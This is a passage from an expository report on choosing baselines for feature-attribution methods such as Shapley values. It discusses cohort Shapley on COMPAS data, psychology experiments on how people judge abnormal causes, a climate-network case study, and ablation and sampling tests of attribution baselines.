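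Cohort Shapley never creates hybrid applicants, because it uses only real people's predictions. It is a form of conditional sampling, so it can give credit to a feature that the model doesn't use. Mase and colleagues see this as an advantage for detecting redlining, in which a lender discriminates by using something associated with race, such as neighbourhood, instead of race itself.

Mase, Owen and Seiler (2021), in *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness*, applied cohort Shapley to COMPAS predictions for 5,278 Black and White defendants in Florida, coded as 1 for reoffending and 0 for not reoffending. Race was not an input to COMPAS, but its attribution was positive for every Black defendant, averaging 0.067, and negative for every White defendant, averaging −0.101. The analysis didn't require the model, because cohort Shapley can work from the predictions alone, unlike the other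 methods compared in *Variable importance without impossible data* (2022).

The White defendants' average is larger for the same reason that the young applicants' was. With cohort Shapley, a feature's scores average to zero over the whole dataset, so the smaller group must have the larger average score. White defendants are the smaller group here, at about 40 percent. If the method had started with only Black defendants, race would have scored zero for all of them.

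These scores don't prove that COMPAS is unfair, and Mase and colleagues draw no conclusion about its fairness. They note that a variable missing from the data could change the size or even the sign of some effects. The method also requires someone to judge who counts as similar. Two applicants with incomes of $40,000 and $45,000 are similar if incomes can differ by up to $10,000, but not if the limit is $2,000. Limits that are too narrow bring back the equal shares that Sundararajan and Najmi warned about.

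### Are peers the fair comparison?

The argument for comparing people with their peers is that it tells them something relevant. Albini and colleagues give the example of bank customers with new accounts and no mortgage. Comparing them with average customers, many of whom own homes and have older accounts, may not help them much, because they can't quickly acquire either. It would be more useful to learn how they differ from customers in a similar financial position. Similarly, a 24-year-old can't quickly acquire 14 years of credit history, but can avoid paying late again.

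Even useful advice may not get an applicant approved. Without the late payment, the refused applicant would have scored 82, and the lender would still have said no. Albini and colleagues avoid this problem by using a baseline of similar applicants who were approved.

The case against peer comparisons is that they make a group's disadvantage look normal. The moving company's software rejected a woman who was a good lifter. Her sex is the main reason for the rejection when she is compared with all applicants, but its attribution is 0 when she is compared with other women. An own-group baseline cannot reveal discrimination against the whole group, because everyone in the group shares the trait that causes it.

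*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) uses the advantaged group as the baseline, meaning the group with the higher rate of favourable decisions. This comparison tests whether the decision would have been different if the software had treated the candidate as a member of that group, which is a sensible thing for an auditor to check. The paper also argues that an average baseline could indicate bias in a decision that used no protected information. That doesn't hold for a weighted sum, because an unused feature has a weight of zero and so scores zero against any baseline.

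Whether a group difference is unfair depends partly on its cause. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) makes this point about university admissions. Whether to adjust test scores for a group's disadvantage depends on whether one thinks that disadvantage lowered the group's scores. The cause also matters for the 18 points that young applicants lose for income. Most people earn less at the start of their careers, and many would accept this as a reason for a lower credit score. If the group were an ethnic minority whose members earned less because employers discriminated against them, the calculation would still give −18, but far fewer people would think an explanation should leave it out.

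If the score is a weighted sum, the lender could report both parts. It could say that the applicant's income lowered her score by 2 points compared with people her age, and by another 18 points because people her age earn less than other applicants. The lender would still have to choose the comparison group. If the applicant is also a nurse who was born abroad, comparing her with other nurses or other immigrants would divide the same 20 points differently.

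## Experiments on how people judge abnormal causes

Janzing and colleagues think the rarer of two conditions that are both needed for a result should get more credit, as lifting did in the moving company's case. Merrick and Taly find this counterintuitive. Psychologists have run experiments on cases with the same structure, asking people how much each of two events caused the result.

### When both causes are needed

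In an 1870 court case, a man had sold gunpowder to a child. The child's mother and aunt hid it where they knew the child could get at it, and the child was injured. The court held that the seller had not caused the injuries, because the mother and aunt had been negligent. In *Causal Superseding*, Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues found it odd that one person's carelessness could decide whether somebody else caused a harm, and they tested whether ordinary people reason the same way.

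Their first experiment gave 60 participants a story in which Sue buys the left half of a pair of bookends and her husband Bill gets the right half from a friend, buying it in one version and stealing it in the other. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that each spouse caused the couple to own the pair. Bill's average rating was 4.80 when he paid and 5.97 when he stole. Sue's fell from 4.40 to 3.37, although she did the same thing in both versions.

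The rise in Bill's rating is abnormal inflation. The fall in Sue's is called superseding.

Participants may have just wanted to excuse Sue, since they thought worse of owning the pair when half of it was stolen. The second experiment, with 120 people, therefore used a good outcome, for which nobody needs an excuse. Billy and Suzy log in to a company computer at the same moment, which happens to delete some emails containing viruses. Suzy's average rating was 4.27 when the company allowed Billy to log in then and 2.90 when it didn't, so superseding also occurs when the outcome is good.

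### When either cause is enough

For the third experiment, Kominsky and colleagues recruited 240 people and varied how the causes combine. Billy and Suzy enter a room at 9 a.m. and set off a motion detector. If the detector needs more than one person, Suzy's rating as a cause drops from 4.11 to 2.46 when the boss has told Billy to stay away. If one person is enough, her rating hardly changes (4.62 and 4.53).

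The fourth experiment replaced the broken rule with an unlikely event. Alex flips a coin and rolls two dice, getting heads and a 12. In one version he needs a total above 2, which is almost certain, and in the other a total above 11, which is very unlikely. When he needed both heads and the dice to win, people rated the coin as a cause at 5.19 with the easy target and 2.88 with the hard one. When either was enough, the ratings hardly differed, at 4.27 and 4.46. These figures come from the 107 participants who understood the game.

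Both of these experiments had people judge only the cause that stayed the same. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, reused the materials to ask about the cause that changed. Their formula for causal judgments made the surprising prediction that when either cause is enough, people should rate a cause lower if it is abnormal. Their two studies found this effect, which they named abnormal deflation. For example, if a professor can get new computers with the approval of either of two committees, the committee that almost never approves anything seems less of a cause.

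That makes four patterns:

- **Abnormal inflation.** When both causes are needed, people rate a cause higher if it is abnormal.
- **Superseding.** When both causes are needed, people rate a cause lower if the other one is abnormal.
- **Abnormal deflation.** When either cause is enough, people rate a cause lower if it is abnormal.
- **No superseding.** When either cause is enough, the normality of the other one makes no difference.

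In *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2019) tested these patterns with exact probabilities. In their scenario, Joe draws one ball from each of two boxes and wins a dollar only if the left-hand ball is green and the right-hand ball is blue. He wins. Participants saw what share of the balls in each box had the winning colour, and rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed that drawing the green ball caused the win. Each share independently took one of ten values from 10 to 100 percent, giving 100 combinations. The 999 participants gave 4,964 ratings. Another 1,013 people did the same for a game in which either ball was enough to win.

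The first three patterns held up. The fourth did not quite hold up, because when either ball was enough, people rated the green ball slightly lower as blue balls became more common. Kominsky and colleagues had far fewer participants and could easily have missed such a small effect.

### Shapley values on the same games

None of these experiments compared people's ratings with Shapley values, so the comparisons below are new calculations, not published findings. They are easy to calculate for Joe's game, where $p$ is the chance of drawing a green ball and $q$ is the chance of drawing a blue one. The background sample is all possible rounds of the game.

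Suppose Joe needs both balls. A reference round with neither ball has probability $(1-p)(1-q)$, and compared with it each ball gets ½. A round with only the blue ball has probability $(1-p)q$, and compared with it the green ball gets all the credit. If the reference round already has a green ball, green gets nothing. Adding these up gives

$$\phi_{\text{green}}=\tfrac12(1-p)(1-q)+(1-p)q=\tfrac12(1-p)(1+q)$$

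Blue's score is the same with $p$ and $q$ exchanged. If either ball is enough, Joe also wins in every reference round that has at least one of them, so there is no difference to explain. Only rounds with neither ball count, and the two balls share the credit:

$$\phi_{\text{green}}=\phi_{\text{blue}}=\tfrac12(1-p)(1-q)$$

With one green ball in ten and nine blue balls in ten, the scores are:

| Baseline | Rule | Green (rare) | Blue (common) |
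|---|---|---|---|
| All possible rounds | Both needed | 0.855 | 0.055 |
| All possible rounds | Either enough | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| All zeros (neither ball) | Both needed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All zeros (neither ball) | Either enough | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The all-zero baseline contains no information about how common either ball is, so it can't produce an effect of normality. When both balls are needed, the population-sampled baseline matches two patterns in people's judgments, which supports Janzing and colleagues on this point. Green's score goes up as green balls become rarer, which is abnormal inflation, and down as blue balls become rarer, which is superseding.

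When either ball is enough, the formula gives the two balls the same score, but people favour the common one. The formula also raises green's score as green balls become rarer, while people lower it.

No other background sample would separate the two balls' scores. A reference round in which Joe drew at least one of the balls gives neither ball any credit, and a round in which he drew neither gives each ball ½, so the scores are equal whatever the mix of rounds. Conditional sampling also produces a tie, because drawing either ball guarantees the win. The failure therefore comes from how Shapley values divide credit, and a developer can't fix it by choosing a more normal baseline. If a lender approved anyone who had either a guarantor or a house, an applicant with both would get equal scores for them whatever population served as the baseline.

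The formula also doesn't reproduce the fourth pattern as Kominsky and colleagues found it, because green's score depends on $q$. The direction of this dependence agrees with the small effect in Morris and colleagues' larger study, but its size looks wrong. In the version of Alex's game where either cause is enough, the coin's Shapley value is 0.243 with the hard dice target and 0.007 with the easy one, while people's ratings differed by 0.19 on a seven-point scale.

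Even when both balls are needed, the Shapley value doesn't perfectly match people's ratings. Morris and colleagues found that when every ball in the right box was blue, people rated the green ball about the same whether the chance of drawing it had been 10 percent or 90 percent, though its Shapley value falls from 0.9 to 0.1 between those cases. The match is better when every ball in the left box is green. Green's Shapley value is then zero however common blue is, and people gave green low ratings that didn't depend on blue either.

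### Rules against frequencies

A background sample shows how often things happen, but people also consider what is allowed when they judge causes. One set of experiments separates these two factors with a story about a department that keeps pens for its administrative assistants and expects professors to buy their own. An assistant and a professor each take a pen, leaving none when the receptionist needs one. People tend to say the professor caused the problem.

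Icard and colleagues describe a version by Roxborough and Cumby in which professors always take pens and assistants never do, which makes the assistant the statistically abnormal one. Participants still tended to say that the professor caused the problem and the assistant didn't.

The professor's and the assistant's actions were both needed to use up the pens, so the Shapley formula applies. With a background sample of ordinary days, the professor's action has a frequency of 1 and the assistant's has a frequency of 0. The professor then gets ½ × (1 − 1) × (1 + 0) = 0 and the assistant gets ½ × (1 − 0) × (1 + 1) = 1, which is the opposite of what people said. To match their answers, the baseline would have to be a day on which the assistant takes a pen, as the rules allow, and the professor doesn't.

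This supports the earlier suggestion of using no late payments as the baseline even when most applicants have paid late. But a prescriptive baseline needs a rule that people agree on. Icard and colleagues also cite a study of controversial issues, including abortion and euthanasia, in which people with opposing moral views made opposing causal judgments about the same actions, so no single baseline could match both sides.

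### When both people break a rule

The formula of Icard and colleagues makes a further prediction. They suppose that people judge a cause by imagining alternatives. If the cause is missing from the imagined alternative, they ask whether it was necessary for the outcome. If it is present, they ask whether it would have been enough. When both causes are needed, the cause is always necessary, and it is enough only if the other one also occurs. The strength of the cause is therefore

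$$(1-p)+pq$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the chances that people imagine each event occurring. These chances depend on rules as well as frequencies. If the other cause is normal, $q$ is close to 1 and the strength is high whatever $p$ is. Abnormal inflation can be larger when the other cause is abnormal too.

Gill, Kominsky and colleagues found this effect in a study of 1,008 people, reported in *Inflated inflation and superseded supersession*. Their full paper, *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment* (2022), gives the effect sizes. Its first experiment had 1,000 participants and used five stories. In one, Sam and Brook take a library's last two copies of a new book, and each either borrows a copy properly or slips it into a bag. Participants rated how much Sam caused the library to run out of copies. The second experiment had 3,000 participants and used stories about malfunctioning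 machine parts and organs.

The table shows how much a cause's rating rose when the cause became abnormal. The results for the two formulas are based on assumed values of 0.9 for a normal event and 0.1 for an abnormal one.

| | Other cause normal | Other cause abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| People, moral rules (1–7 scale) | 2.30 | 2.75 |
| People, machine parts and organs (1–7 scale) | 0.98 | 1.55 |
| Icard and colleagues' formula | 0.08 | 0.72 |
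| Shapley value | 0.76 | 0.44 |

The Shapley value predicts the reverse of what people did, and this doesn't depend on the choice of 0.9 and 0.1. Lowering green's probability from $p_1$ to $p_0$ raises its Shapley value by $\tfrac12(p_1-p_0)(1+q)$, an amount that grows as the other cause becomes more normal.

The finding seems solid for rules. Gill and colleagues registered the prediction in advance, and although the two ranges of uncertainty in the moral experiment overlap slightly, the larger experiment shows a clearer gap. The finding may not extend to frequencies. When Gill and colleagues reanalysed the data from Joe's game, they found no sign that inflation depended on how common the other ball was. That result counts against Icard and colleagues' formula, but it doesn't support the Shapley value either, which implies a large dependence in the other direction.

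### Quillien's effect-size model

In *When do we think that X caused Y?*, Quillien proposes an alternative to both formulas, in which people look for causes that would bring about the outcome in a wide range of circumstances. A lit match will start a forest fire under many conditions, while oxygen contributes to one only if something else ignites the wood.

To score a cause, the model generates many possible versions of the situation, with common events appearing more often. In each version it changes the cause and records how much the outcome changes. It then averages these changes and puts them on a standard scale, as scientists do when they report the size of an effect. In games like Joe's, the result is simply the correlation, across possible rounds, between drawing a green ball and winning. Working this out gives

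$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-p)}{1-pq}}\ \text{ if both are needed,}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{p(1-q)}{p+q-pq}}\ \text{ if either is enough.}$$

When Joe has a one in ten chance of drawing a green ball and a nine in ten chance of drawing a blue one, green scores 0.94 and blue 0.10 if he needs both to win. If either is enough, the scores swap, because whether he wins then depends almost entirely on whether he draws blue.

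So this model produces abnormal deflation, which Shapley values can't produce with any baseline, partly because the model doesn't have to satisfy completeness. If either ball is enough, Joe was 91 percent likely to win anyway, and the Shapley values must sum to the remaining 0.09. Correlations have no fixed total, and people's ratings don't seem to either. In Gill and colleagues' experiments, a rule-breaker's rating rose most when the other person had also broken a rule, which would be hard to explain if the two ratings had to add up to a fixed total.

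Quillien compared the model with several others on Morris and colleagues' data. When both balls were needed, a version that scales each ball's score relative to the other's fitted the data better than any rival. When either ball was enough, this version tied for best with Icard and colleagues' formula and one other model.

In the version of Alex's game where either cause is enough, the model gives the coin a score of 0.97 with the hard dice target and 0.12 with the easy one, but people's ratings barely differed. The model also usually fails to reproduce Gill and colleagues' finding. With the same 0.9 and 0.1 as before, it predicts inflation of 0.26 when the other cause is normal and 0.20 when it is abnormal. It matches more of the four original patterns than Shapley values do, but no formula here matches all the results.

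### Games with more causes

Quillien and Lucas tested the effect-size model on games with three or four urns. In each game, a player draws a ball from every urn and wins by getting the right combination of colours. Participants rated from 1 to 9 the extent to which the player won because of each coloured ball. The Shapley values in the last column were again calculated for this report, with all possible rounds as the background sample.

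| Game and number of participants | Chance of the draw | People's average rating | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of four colours needed, player gets all four (37) | 10% (two urns) | 6.45 | 0.39 |
| | 90% (two urns) | 5.35 | 0.04 |
| Two of three needed, player gets all three (275) | 5% | 5.67 | 0.245 |
| | 50% | 6.57 | 0.234 |
| | 95% | 5.20 | 0.020 |
| Two of three needed, player misses the 95% draw (267) | 5% | 7.44 | 0.56 |
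| | 50% | 6.42 | 0.33 |
| Orange and at least one purple needed, player gets all three (part of a study of 545) | Orange, 95% | 7.44 | 0.048 |
| | Purple, 90% | 6.17 | 0.046 |
| | Purple, 5% | 4.11 | 0.046 |

Shapley values rank the draws correctly in the first and third games. Icard and colleagues' formula fails on the first, because no single draw was necessary there and the formula favours common events in such cases. In the second game, Shapley values rank the 5 percent draw slightly above the 50 percent one, but people clearly preferred the 50 percent draw. In the last game, the two purple balls tie because either was sufficient, while people rated the likelier one two points higher. This is another case of abnormal deflation, in a different game with different participants.

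The effect-size model correlated at 0.99 with people's average ratings in the second and third games combined. Icard and colleagues' formula did better in the study with orange and purple balls, with a correlation of 0.98 compared with 0.80 for the effect-size model.

The second and third games have the same rules and urns and differ only in whether the player missed the easiest draw, yet people's ranking of the 5 percent and 50 percent draws reversed. Quillien and Lucas conclude that people imagine alternatives that are likely and close to what happened. Their best estimate is that people imagining an alternative keep each event as it happened 73 percent of the time and otherwise redraw it from the usual odds. When Quillien and Lucas instead assumed that people ignored what had happened, the effect-size model's correlation fell to 0.25.

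This means people compare the actual case with something like the same case, altered in one or two respects that could easily have gone differently, rather than with a typical member of the population. A baseline of similar cases, such as Albini and colleagues' similar approved applicants, is closer to that than a random sample is, but it still wouldn't break the tie between two sufficient causes.

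Normality can also matter much less than whether the cause made a difference to the outcome. In a fourth study, 357 people watched clips of a pinball game in which a flipper at the top sends the ball left or right, towards one of two lower flippers. When the lower flipper on the other side pointed away from the goal, people gave the top flipper an average rating of 7.11 for the win. When it pointed towards the goal, so that the ball would have scored either way, they gave it 4.95. Making the top flipper's direction unlikely instead of likely added only about 0.3 points in the first case and nothing in the second.

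### Which group needs explaining

The experiments so far give people a fixed set of odds or rules, but people explaining a difference between two groups have to supply the norm themselves. In *Gender Gaps* (1991), Dale Miller, who co-wrote *Norm Theory*, worked with Taylor and Buck to study how people explain differences between men and women. Explanations of differences in voting were mostly about women, while explanations of differences between male and female elementary school teachers were mostly about men. Apparently people picture a voter as a man and a schoolteacher as a woman, and explain the group that doesn't match.

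The difference between women and men is logically symmetric, but the choice of baseline can make their attribution scores asymmetric. Suppose a model gives a woman a 60 percent chance of voting for some candidate and an otherwise identical man a 50 percent chance. If half of the background sample are women, being a woman scores +5 points and being a man scores −5, so both need equal explanation. If the baseline is a man, being a woman scores +10 and being a man scores 0.

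People explain voting as if they were comparing voters with a male baseline. Men and women vote in roughly equal numbers, so this can't be because men are the usual case. The voting result is therefore better evidence than the teacher result that people's norm can come from a stereotype rather than from frequency, since most teachers are women and frequency could explain that norm. A developer who samples voters at random would get a different norm from the one many readers have in mind, and arguably a fairer one.

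Hegarty and Pratto (2001), in *The Effects of Social Category Norms and Stereotypes on Explanations for Intergroup Differences*, found a similar asymmetry for sexual orientation. People explaining differences between gay and straight men focused on gay men. Straight men, whom people treated as the norm, are also the large majority, so a baseline sampled from the population would also make gay men look more unusual, just as it made young applicants look more unusual than older ones. A match with people's intuitions is therefore not always evidence that a baseline is a good one, because both can make a minority the thing to be explained.

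### From stories to software

Most of these studies use vignettes, short stories in which the experimenter changes one detail and keeps everything else the same, so they are good at showing that the detail matters. Participants are also told exactly how the outcome depends on its causes, which puts them in the same position as someone who knows a model's formula and has to explain one of its decisions. The studies are therefore strong evidence that normality affects which cause people in that position cite.

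A refused loan applicant receives a list of scores instead of choosing a cause, and usually doesn't know the formula. Two lines of research come closer to this situation. In *Functional rule inference from causal selection explanations* (2024), participants tried to work out the rule behind the results of random draws from urns. Those who also learned which cause a person would select got significantly closer to the rule than those who saw only the results. Gill and colleagues mention experiments by Kirfel and others in which people who heard a causal statement could infer what was normal. If applicants do the same, someone who reads that income was the main reason for a refusal may conclude that their income is unusually low, even if the software compared it with a baseline unrelated to what is usual. None of the experiments above tested that inference with real attribution scores.

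The format of the information may also matter. Gill and colleagues cite studies of a related task, inferring causes from data, in which prescriptive norms had an effect when the information came as a story but not when it came as numbers, the form attribution scores take. Stories are weaker at conveying frequencies. In Icard and colleagues' vignettes, statistical norms inflated causal judgments less than half as much as moral norms did.

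Researchers also dispute what people mean when they agree that Sam "caused" a shortage. People may partly mean that Sam is to blame. Their answers could also depend on what the characters know, which Kirfel and Lagnado's *Statistical norm effects in causal cognition* describes as an often neglected factor and controls for in its experiments. An applicant's debt ratio has no knowledge and can't be blamed, so results for dice, coloured balls and machine parts are a better guide to software than results for thieves.

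Those results still concern events that either happen or don't. Income varies by degree, and an income of 40,000 dollars can be common yet far below the mean, as it was for the lender's five applicants. Attribution scores depend on distance from the baseline, but these experiments varied only how rare or how improper an event was, so they can't settle whether a reader would judge an income abnormal by its rarity or by its distance from the baseline.

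## Experiments that change the baseline and hold the model fixed

A researcher explaining a model's output can set the baseline directly, leave everything else alone and see how this affects the explanation. A psychologist who changes what is normal in a story has to rely on participants to absorb the change.

The clearest experiment of this kind is the climate study mentioned earlier, *Carefully choose the baseline* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022). It used 80 runs of a climate simulation covering 1850 to 2100. A neural network receives a map of one year's temperatures from one run, divided into 10,512 cells, and estimates that year's global average temperature across all 80 runs. Averaging over the runs cancels out chance fluctuations such as El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, so the network has to learn which parts of a map reflect the long-term trend. Its average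 error was about 0.07°C on runs not used in training.

They then took one run's map for 2022, for which the network predicted 15.4°C, and explained that prediction against four baselines:

| Baseline map | Prediction for the baseline | Gap to explain | Where the attributions are strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0°C everywhere | About 0°C | +15.4°C | Between 55°S and 55°N, and parts of Antarctica |
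| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | Northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

Many parts of the deep tropics appear important with the zero map as the baseline, but not with the other three. The Himalayas are among the most important regions when compared with the nineteenth century or the end of the twenty-first, but not when compared with the zero map.

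Mamalakis and colleagues ran everything twice, once with integrated gradients and once with Deep SHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values for neural networks. The two methods gave almost identical maps for every baseline, so in this experiment the choice of baseline mattered far more than the choice of method. They suspect that the methods agreed because their network is small and its task nearly linear, so larger networks may behave differently. They also advise using the same baseline for all methods in a comparison, because different baselines ask different questions, and the resulting differences will look like disagreements between the methods.

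The 2025 and 2070–2100 maps are foils in Lipton's sense, since we can sensibly ask why 2022 was cooler than the end of the century without considering that period normal.

Some large departures from the baseline received almost no attribution, including the strong warming of the high latitudes between 1850–1880 and 2022 and the strong El Niño in the 2025 map. Mamalakis and colleagues suggest that high-latitude temperatures vary too much to indicate the trend reliably, and that the network has learned to disregard El Niño. A person asked why 2025 was warmer than 2022 might well mention El Niño, because it was unusual. The attributions omit it because they explain the network's estimate of the trend, and the network doesn't use El Niño to make that estimate.

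Mamalakis and colleagues think several baselines are useful mainly for models that predict quantities. They argue that a single uninformative baseline should be enough in classification, because the classes already supply the alternatives. The loan example suggests that one baseline is not enough for classification either. Contrasting refusal with approval leaves open which other applicant to use for comparison, and each of the four features was the main reason for the refusal under one of four baselines.

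### Early attempts to rank baselines

The climate study leaves open which baseline is best. Other researchers have tried to answer that question, usually with an ablation test. They rank the features by attribution, remove the top ones and record how far the model's output falls. If the top-ranked features are the ones the model relies on, the output should fall quickly.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* reports such tests on 1,000 photographs that a network had classified correctly. The tests removed pixels by giving them an average value or by blurring them. Baselines drawn from the training images, or made of uniformly random pixels, beat most of the others. A blurred copy of the photograph did as well as these baselines when the test also removed pixels by blurring. When another test removed a whole box around the centre of the attributions, all the baselines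 performed about equally and only slightly better than random noise, perhaps because the object in a photograph is usually near the middle.

The blurred baseline sets a local standard of normality. Each pixel's reference value is an average of the pixel and its neighbours, so a pixel that looks like its surroundings gets little attribution, while an edge or a speck gets a lot.

Picking the explanation that looks most sensible can go badly wrong. The same article describes a set of handwritten digits in which the brightness of a patch in the top left corner reveals the answer. A network trained on these images got over 99 percent right by relying heavily on the patch. A simple edge detector, which traces the outline of the digit, produces the picture that most people would expect. Attributions with training images as the baseline correctly highlight the patch, but they look wrong to anyone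 who doesn't know about it.

In *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) ran ablation tests on tabular data instead of images. Their five datasets covered body movements, card fraud, crime rates in US communities, spam and the COMPAS records of defendants. They combined four attribution methods with six kinds of baseline, masked the top-ranked features with random noise and measured how much worse the model's classifications became.

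No baseline was consistently best. A constant baseline, a blurred one, a sample of training cases and a noisy copy of the case being explained all did reasonably well. Uniformly random values and the case furthest from the one being explained often did no better than a random control. Uniformly random values had done well on photographs, but that result didn't carry over.

The constant baseline was zero, but Haug and colleagues had standardized every continuous feature, so for those features zero meant the average. Their results therefore support using an average baseline for continuous data and say little about raw zeros. (They coded categories as whole numbers, for which zero is just the first category on the list.)

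Haug and colleagues suggest that attributions get better as the baseline comes closer to the distribution of real data. That fits the poor results for uniform values, but it fits the noisy copies less well. The noisy copies scatter around the explained case, not the population, so they contain almost no information about what is usual. If the model is a weighted sum, a feature's attribution against a noisy copy is its weight times a random number centred on zero, so the features with the largest weights tend to get the largest scores, positive or negative. The test also used noise to mask features, which may have given these baselines an advantage.

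### The test has a baseline too

A test that removes a feature has to put something in its place, and the replacement is itself a baseline. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) applied more than 15 attribution methods to a standard image network and scored them on over 2,000 photographs with the deletion test, which replaces the most important pixels first. They kept the explanations fixed and varied only the replacement, trying 11 kinds that included noise, black, the average colour and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed greatly with the replacement.

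Picard and colleagues prove that this happens even in linear models. When the test replaces features with zeros, the best possible scores go to integrated gradients, input × gradient and two methods that hide parts of the input, Occlusion and RISE. When the test adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a feature, the best scores go to saliency and SmoothGrad, which report only the model's slope. Saliency uses the slope at the actual input, and SmoothGrad averages the slope over noisy copies of the input.

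The lender's formula shows why. The table gives the distance, in either direction, that the refused applicant's score of 67 moves when a test replaces one feature:

| Replacement | Income | Debt ratio | Late payments | Years of history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 40 | 70 | 15 | 12 |
| The average applicant's value | 20 | 10 | 0 | 12 |
| Actual value plus noise between 0 and 1 (average effect) | 0.5 | 1 | 7.5 | 1.5 |

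Debt moves the score most in the first test, income in the second and late payments in the third. An explanation that names debt as the main factor would pass the first test and fail the other two. The noise test's result for debt doesn't depend on how much debt the applicant has, because adding half a percentage point to the debt ratio lowers the score by one point whether the ratio was 5 percent or 50.

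The first two rows contain the absolute values of the attributions against zero and against the average applicant, because in a weighted sum, replacing a feature with a reference value changes the score by exactly the feature's attribution against that reference. A deletion test that fills in averages therefore measures how closely an explanation agrees with attributions against the average, so using it to choose between a zero baseline and an average one favors the average from the start. The match isn't exact in complicated models, but the success of the blurred baseline in the blurring test suggests that the same thing happens there.

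A related test, insertion, starts from an image made entirely of replacement pixels and restores the most important original ones first. Picard and colleagues found that its rankings were much more stable than deletion's. But about 80 percent of the insertion score came from images very unlike any in the training data, so the score may mostly reflect how the network reacts to them. The deletion score came mostly from fairly normal images, which makes it more relevant but more sensitive to the replacement.

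### Looking for a neutral reference

The circularity would matter less if some replacement were neutral. Picard and colleagues looked for one that removes information without making the image too unlike real ones, but no existing replacement did both. With most replacements, the network usually still assigned some class with confidence even after they had replaced the whole photograph.

Realistic replacements have a different problem. Suppose a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If a test deletes the snow and uses software to fill the gap with something plausible, the software will add more snow. The prediction then hardly changes, so the snow looks unimportant. Normal baselines can hide a model's reliance on common features in the same way.

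Picard and colleagues conclude that a good replacement must be tailored to the model. They generated an image that produces zeros in the layer just before the network's output, so that no information reaches the final step. This image removed information more effectively than the standard replacements while staying closer to the training data. It looked very different for different networks, and a person would have no reason to see it as blank. This kind of absence baseline is relative to a model, much as a normal baseline is relative to a population.

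*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) also defines the reference by the model's behaviour, in this case its output. The reference is a prediction that gives every class the same probability, or 0.1 percent each for a network with 1,000 classes. The method starts from the actual image and changes it in small steps that push the prediction towards this even spread. It adds up the slopes along the way to produce the attributions. The image at the end of the path serves as the baseline, although nobody chose it directly.

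An even spread represents the absence of evidence for any class. It isn't a norm in either sense, because it is neither what the network usually predicts nor what it ought to predict. Hentschel proposed choosing a background sample to match the average prediction, which also fixes the reference by its output, but that output is a statistical norm. Martino and Tschiatschek mention that their reference could instead favour one chosen class or split the probability between two. The explanation would then answer "why this rather than that?".

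Martino and Tschiatschek compared their method with ten others on six image networks. On a version of the insertion test that also checks the size of the attributions, theirs had the highest average on five of the six. On ResNet-18, it scored 0.597, against 0.443 for ordinary integrated gradients. On the plain insertion and deletion tests, a method whose path runs from a blurred image to the sharp one did best of the ten existing methods and usually beat theirs. They acknowledge that this method may have led partly because the tests removed pixels by blurring.

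These results can't show that an evenly spread prediction is a better reference, because the new method also changes the path and smooths the image along it. Versions with the same reference but no smoothing did worse, so at least some of the improvement comes from the smoothing. The path can also stop before the prediction is fully even, and the scores then measure the difference from the stopping point.

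Zero baselines remain common even where they fit badly. In *OperatorSHAP*, Stiller, Czaja and colleagues (2026) explain networks that predict physical processes such as air flow around a cylinder. They mostly use a zero baseline because it is the easiest to interpret and allows comparisons between cases, but they note that it sometimes creates physically implausible inputs that disrupt the network's predictions. For instance, setting the velocity in one patch of moving air to zero would put a block of still air in the middle of the flow.

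One of their experiments uses the baseline to define the output being explained. They replace the network's prediction at a point with 1 if the prediction is closer to its value for the actual input than to its value for the baseline, and with 0 otherwise. Integrated gradients then gives every region a score of zero, because the output has no slope on either side of its jump from 0 to 1, but Shapley values still work. A lender that applied integrated gradients to its approvals and refusals, instead of to its numerical scores, would also get zero for every input.

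### Drawing the same baseline again

The baseline can also change by accident, from one random draw to the next, when the background sample is small. Hwang and colleagues measured the effect on KernelSHAP. They trained a model once, explained each prediction five times, each time with 100 randomly drawn background cases, and compared the runs in pairs.

The results varied widely between datasets. For a neural network trained on a credit dataset with 45,000 borrowers, the top-ranked feature differed in 42.9 percent of the pairs, and about two thirds of the borrowers had at least two different top features across the five runs. The top feature differed in only 4.4 percent of the pairs on a small set of German credit records, and in 5.9 percent on a set of diabetes patients.

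Hwang and colleagues don't blame all of this on the background sample, since KernelSHAP may also sample which combinations of features to try. But the larger credit dataset has only ten features, and the software was allowed enough computation to try all 1,024 combinations, so the background sample is probably the main cause there. Using 1,600 background cases instead of 100 reduced the share of pairs with different top-three features from 49 to 19 percent.

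The scores moved much less than the rankings. When several features have nearly equal scores, a tiny change can put a different one on top. A developer who reads the whole list may find this somewhat reassuring, but an applicant who hears only the main reason could still be given a different one. Near-ties also don't explain every change in rank. In one German case, which the model rated as a bad risk with 94 percent probability, the score for existing loans ranged from 0.004 to 0.084 and its rank from eleventh to second. This case was unusually unstable. The typical German applicant had three features that stayed near the top in at least four runs out of five.

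Using cluster centres made the runs agree much better with one another, so a developer who looked only at consistency would choose them. But it also moved the explanations away from those based on the full training data. For a decision tree on the large credit dataset, the top three features differed from the full-data result in 89 percent of comparisons with cluster centres and 6 percent with random samples.

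If the intended norm is "everyone in the data", these differences are errors, and a larger sample reduces them. But in the climate study, more data would never make the answers from the 1850–1880 and 2070–2100 baselines agree.

### Eight baselines in front of readers

Unlike these tests, the experiment in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* had people read the explanations. Its 37 participants, including five professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases of possible fraud, bad credit and other risks. They saw the model's risk score, a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values, and short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". They decided whether the case was risky, then said how confident they were and whether the explanation was clear or confusing. In some reviews they got no explanation.

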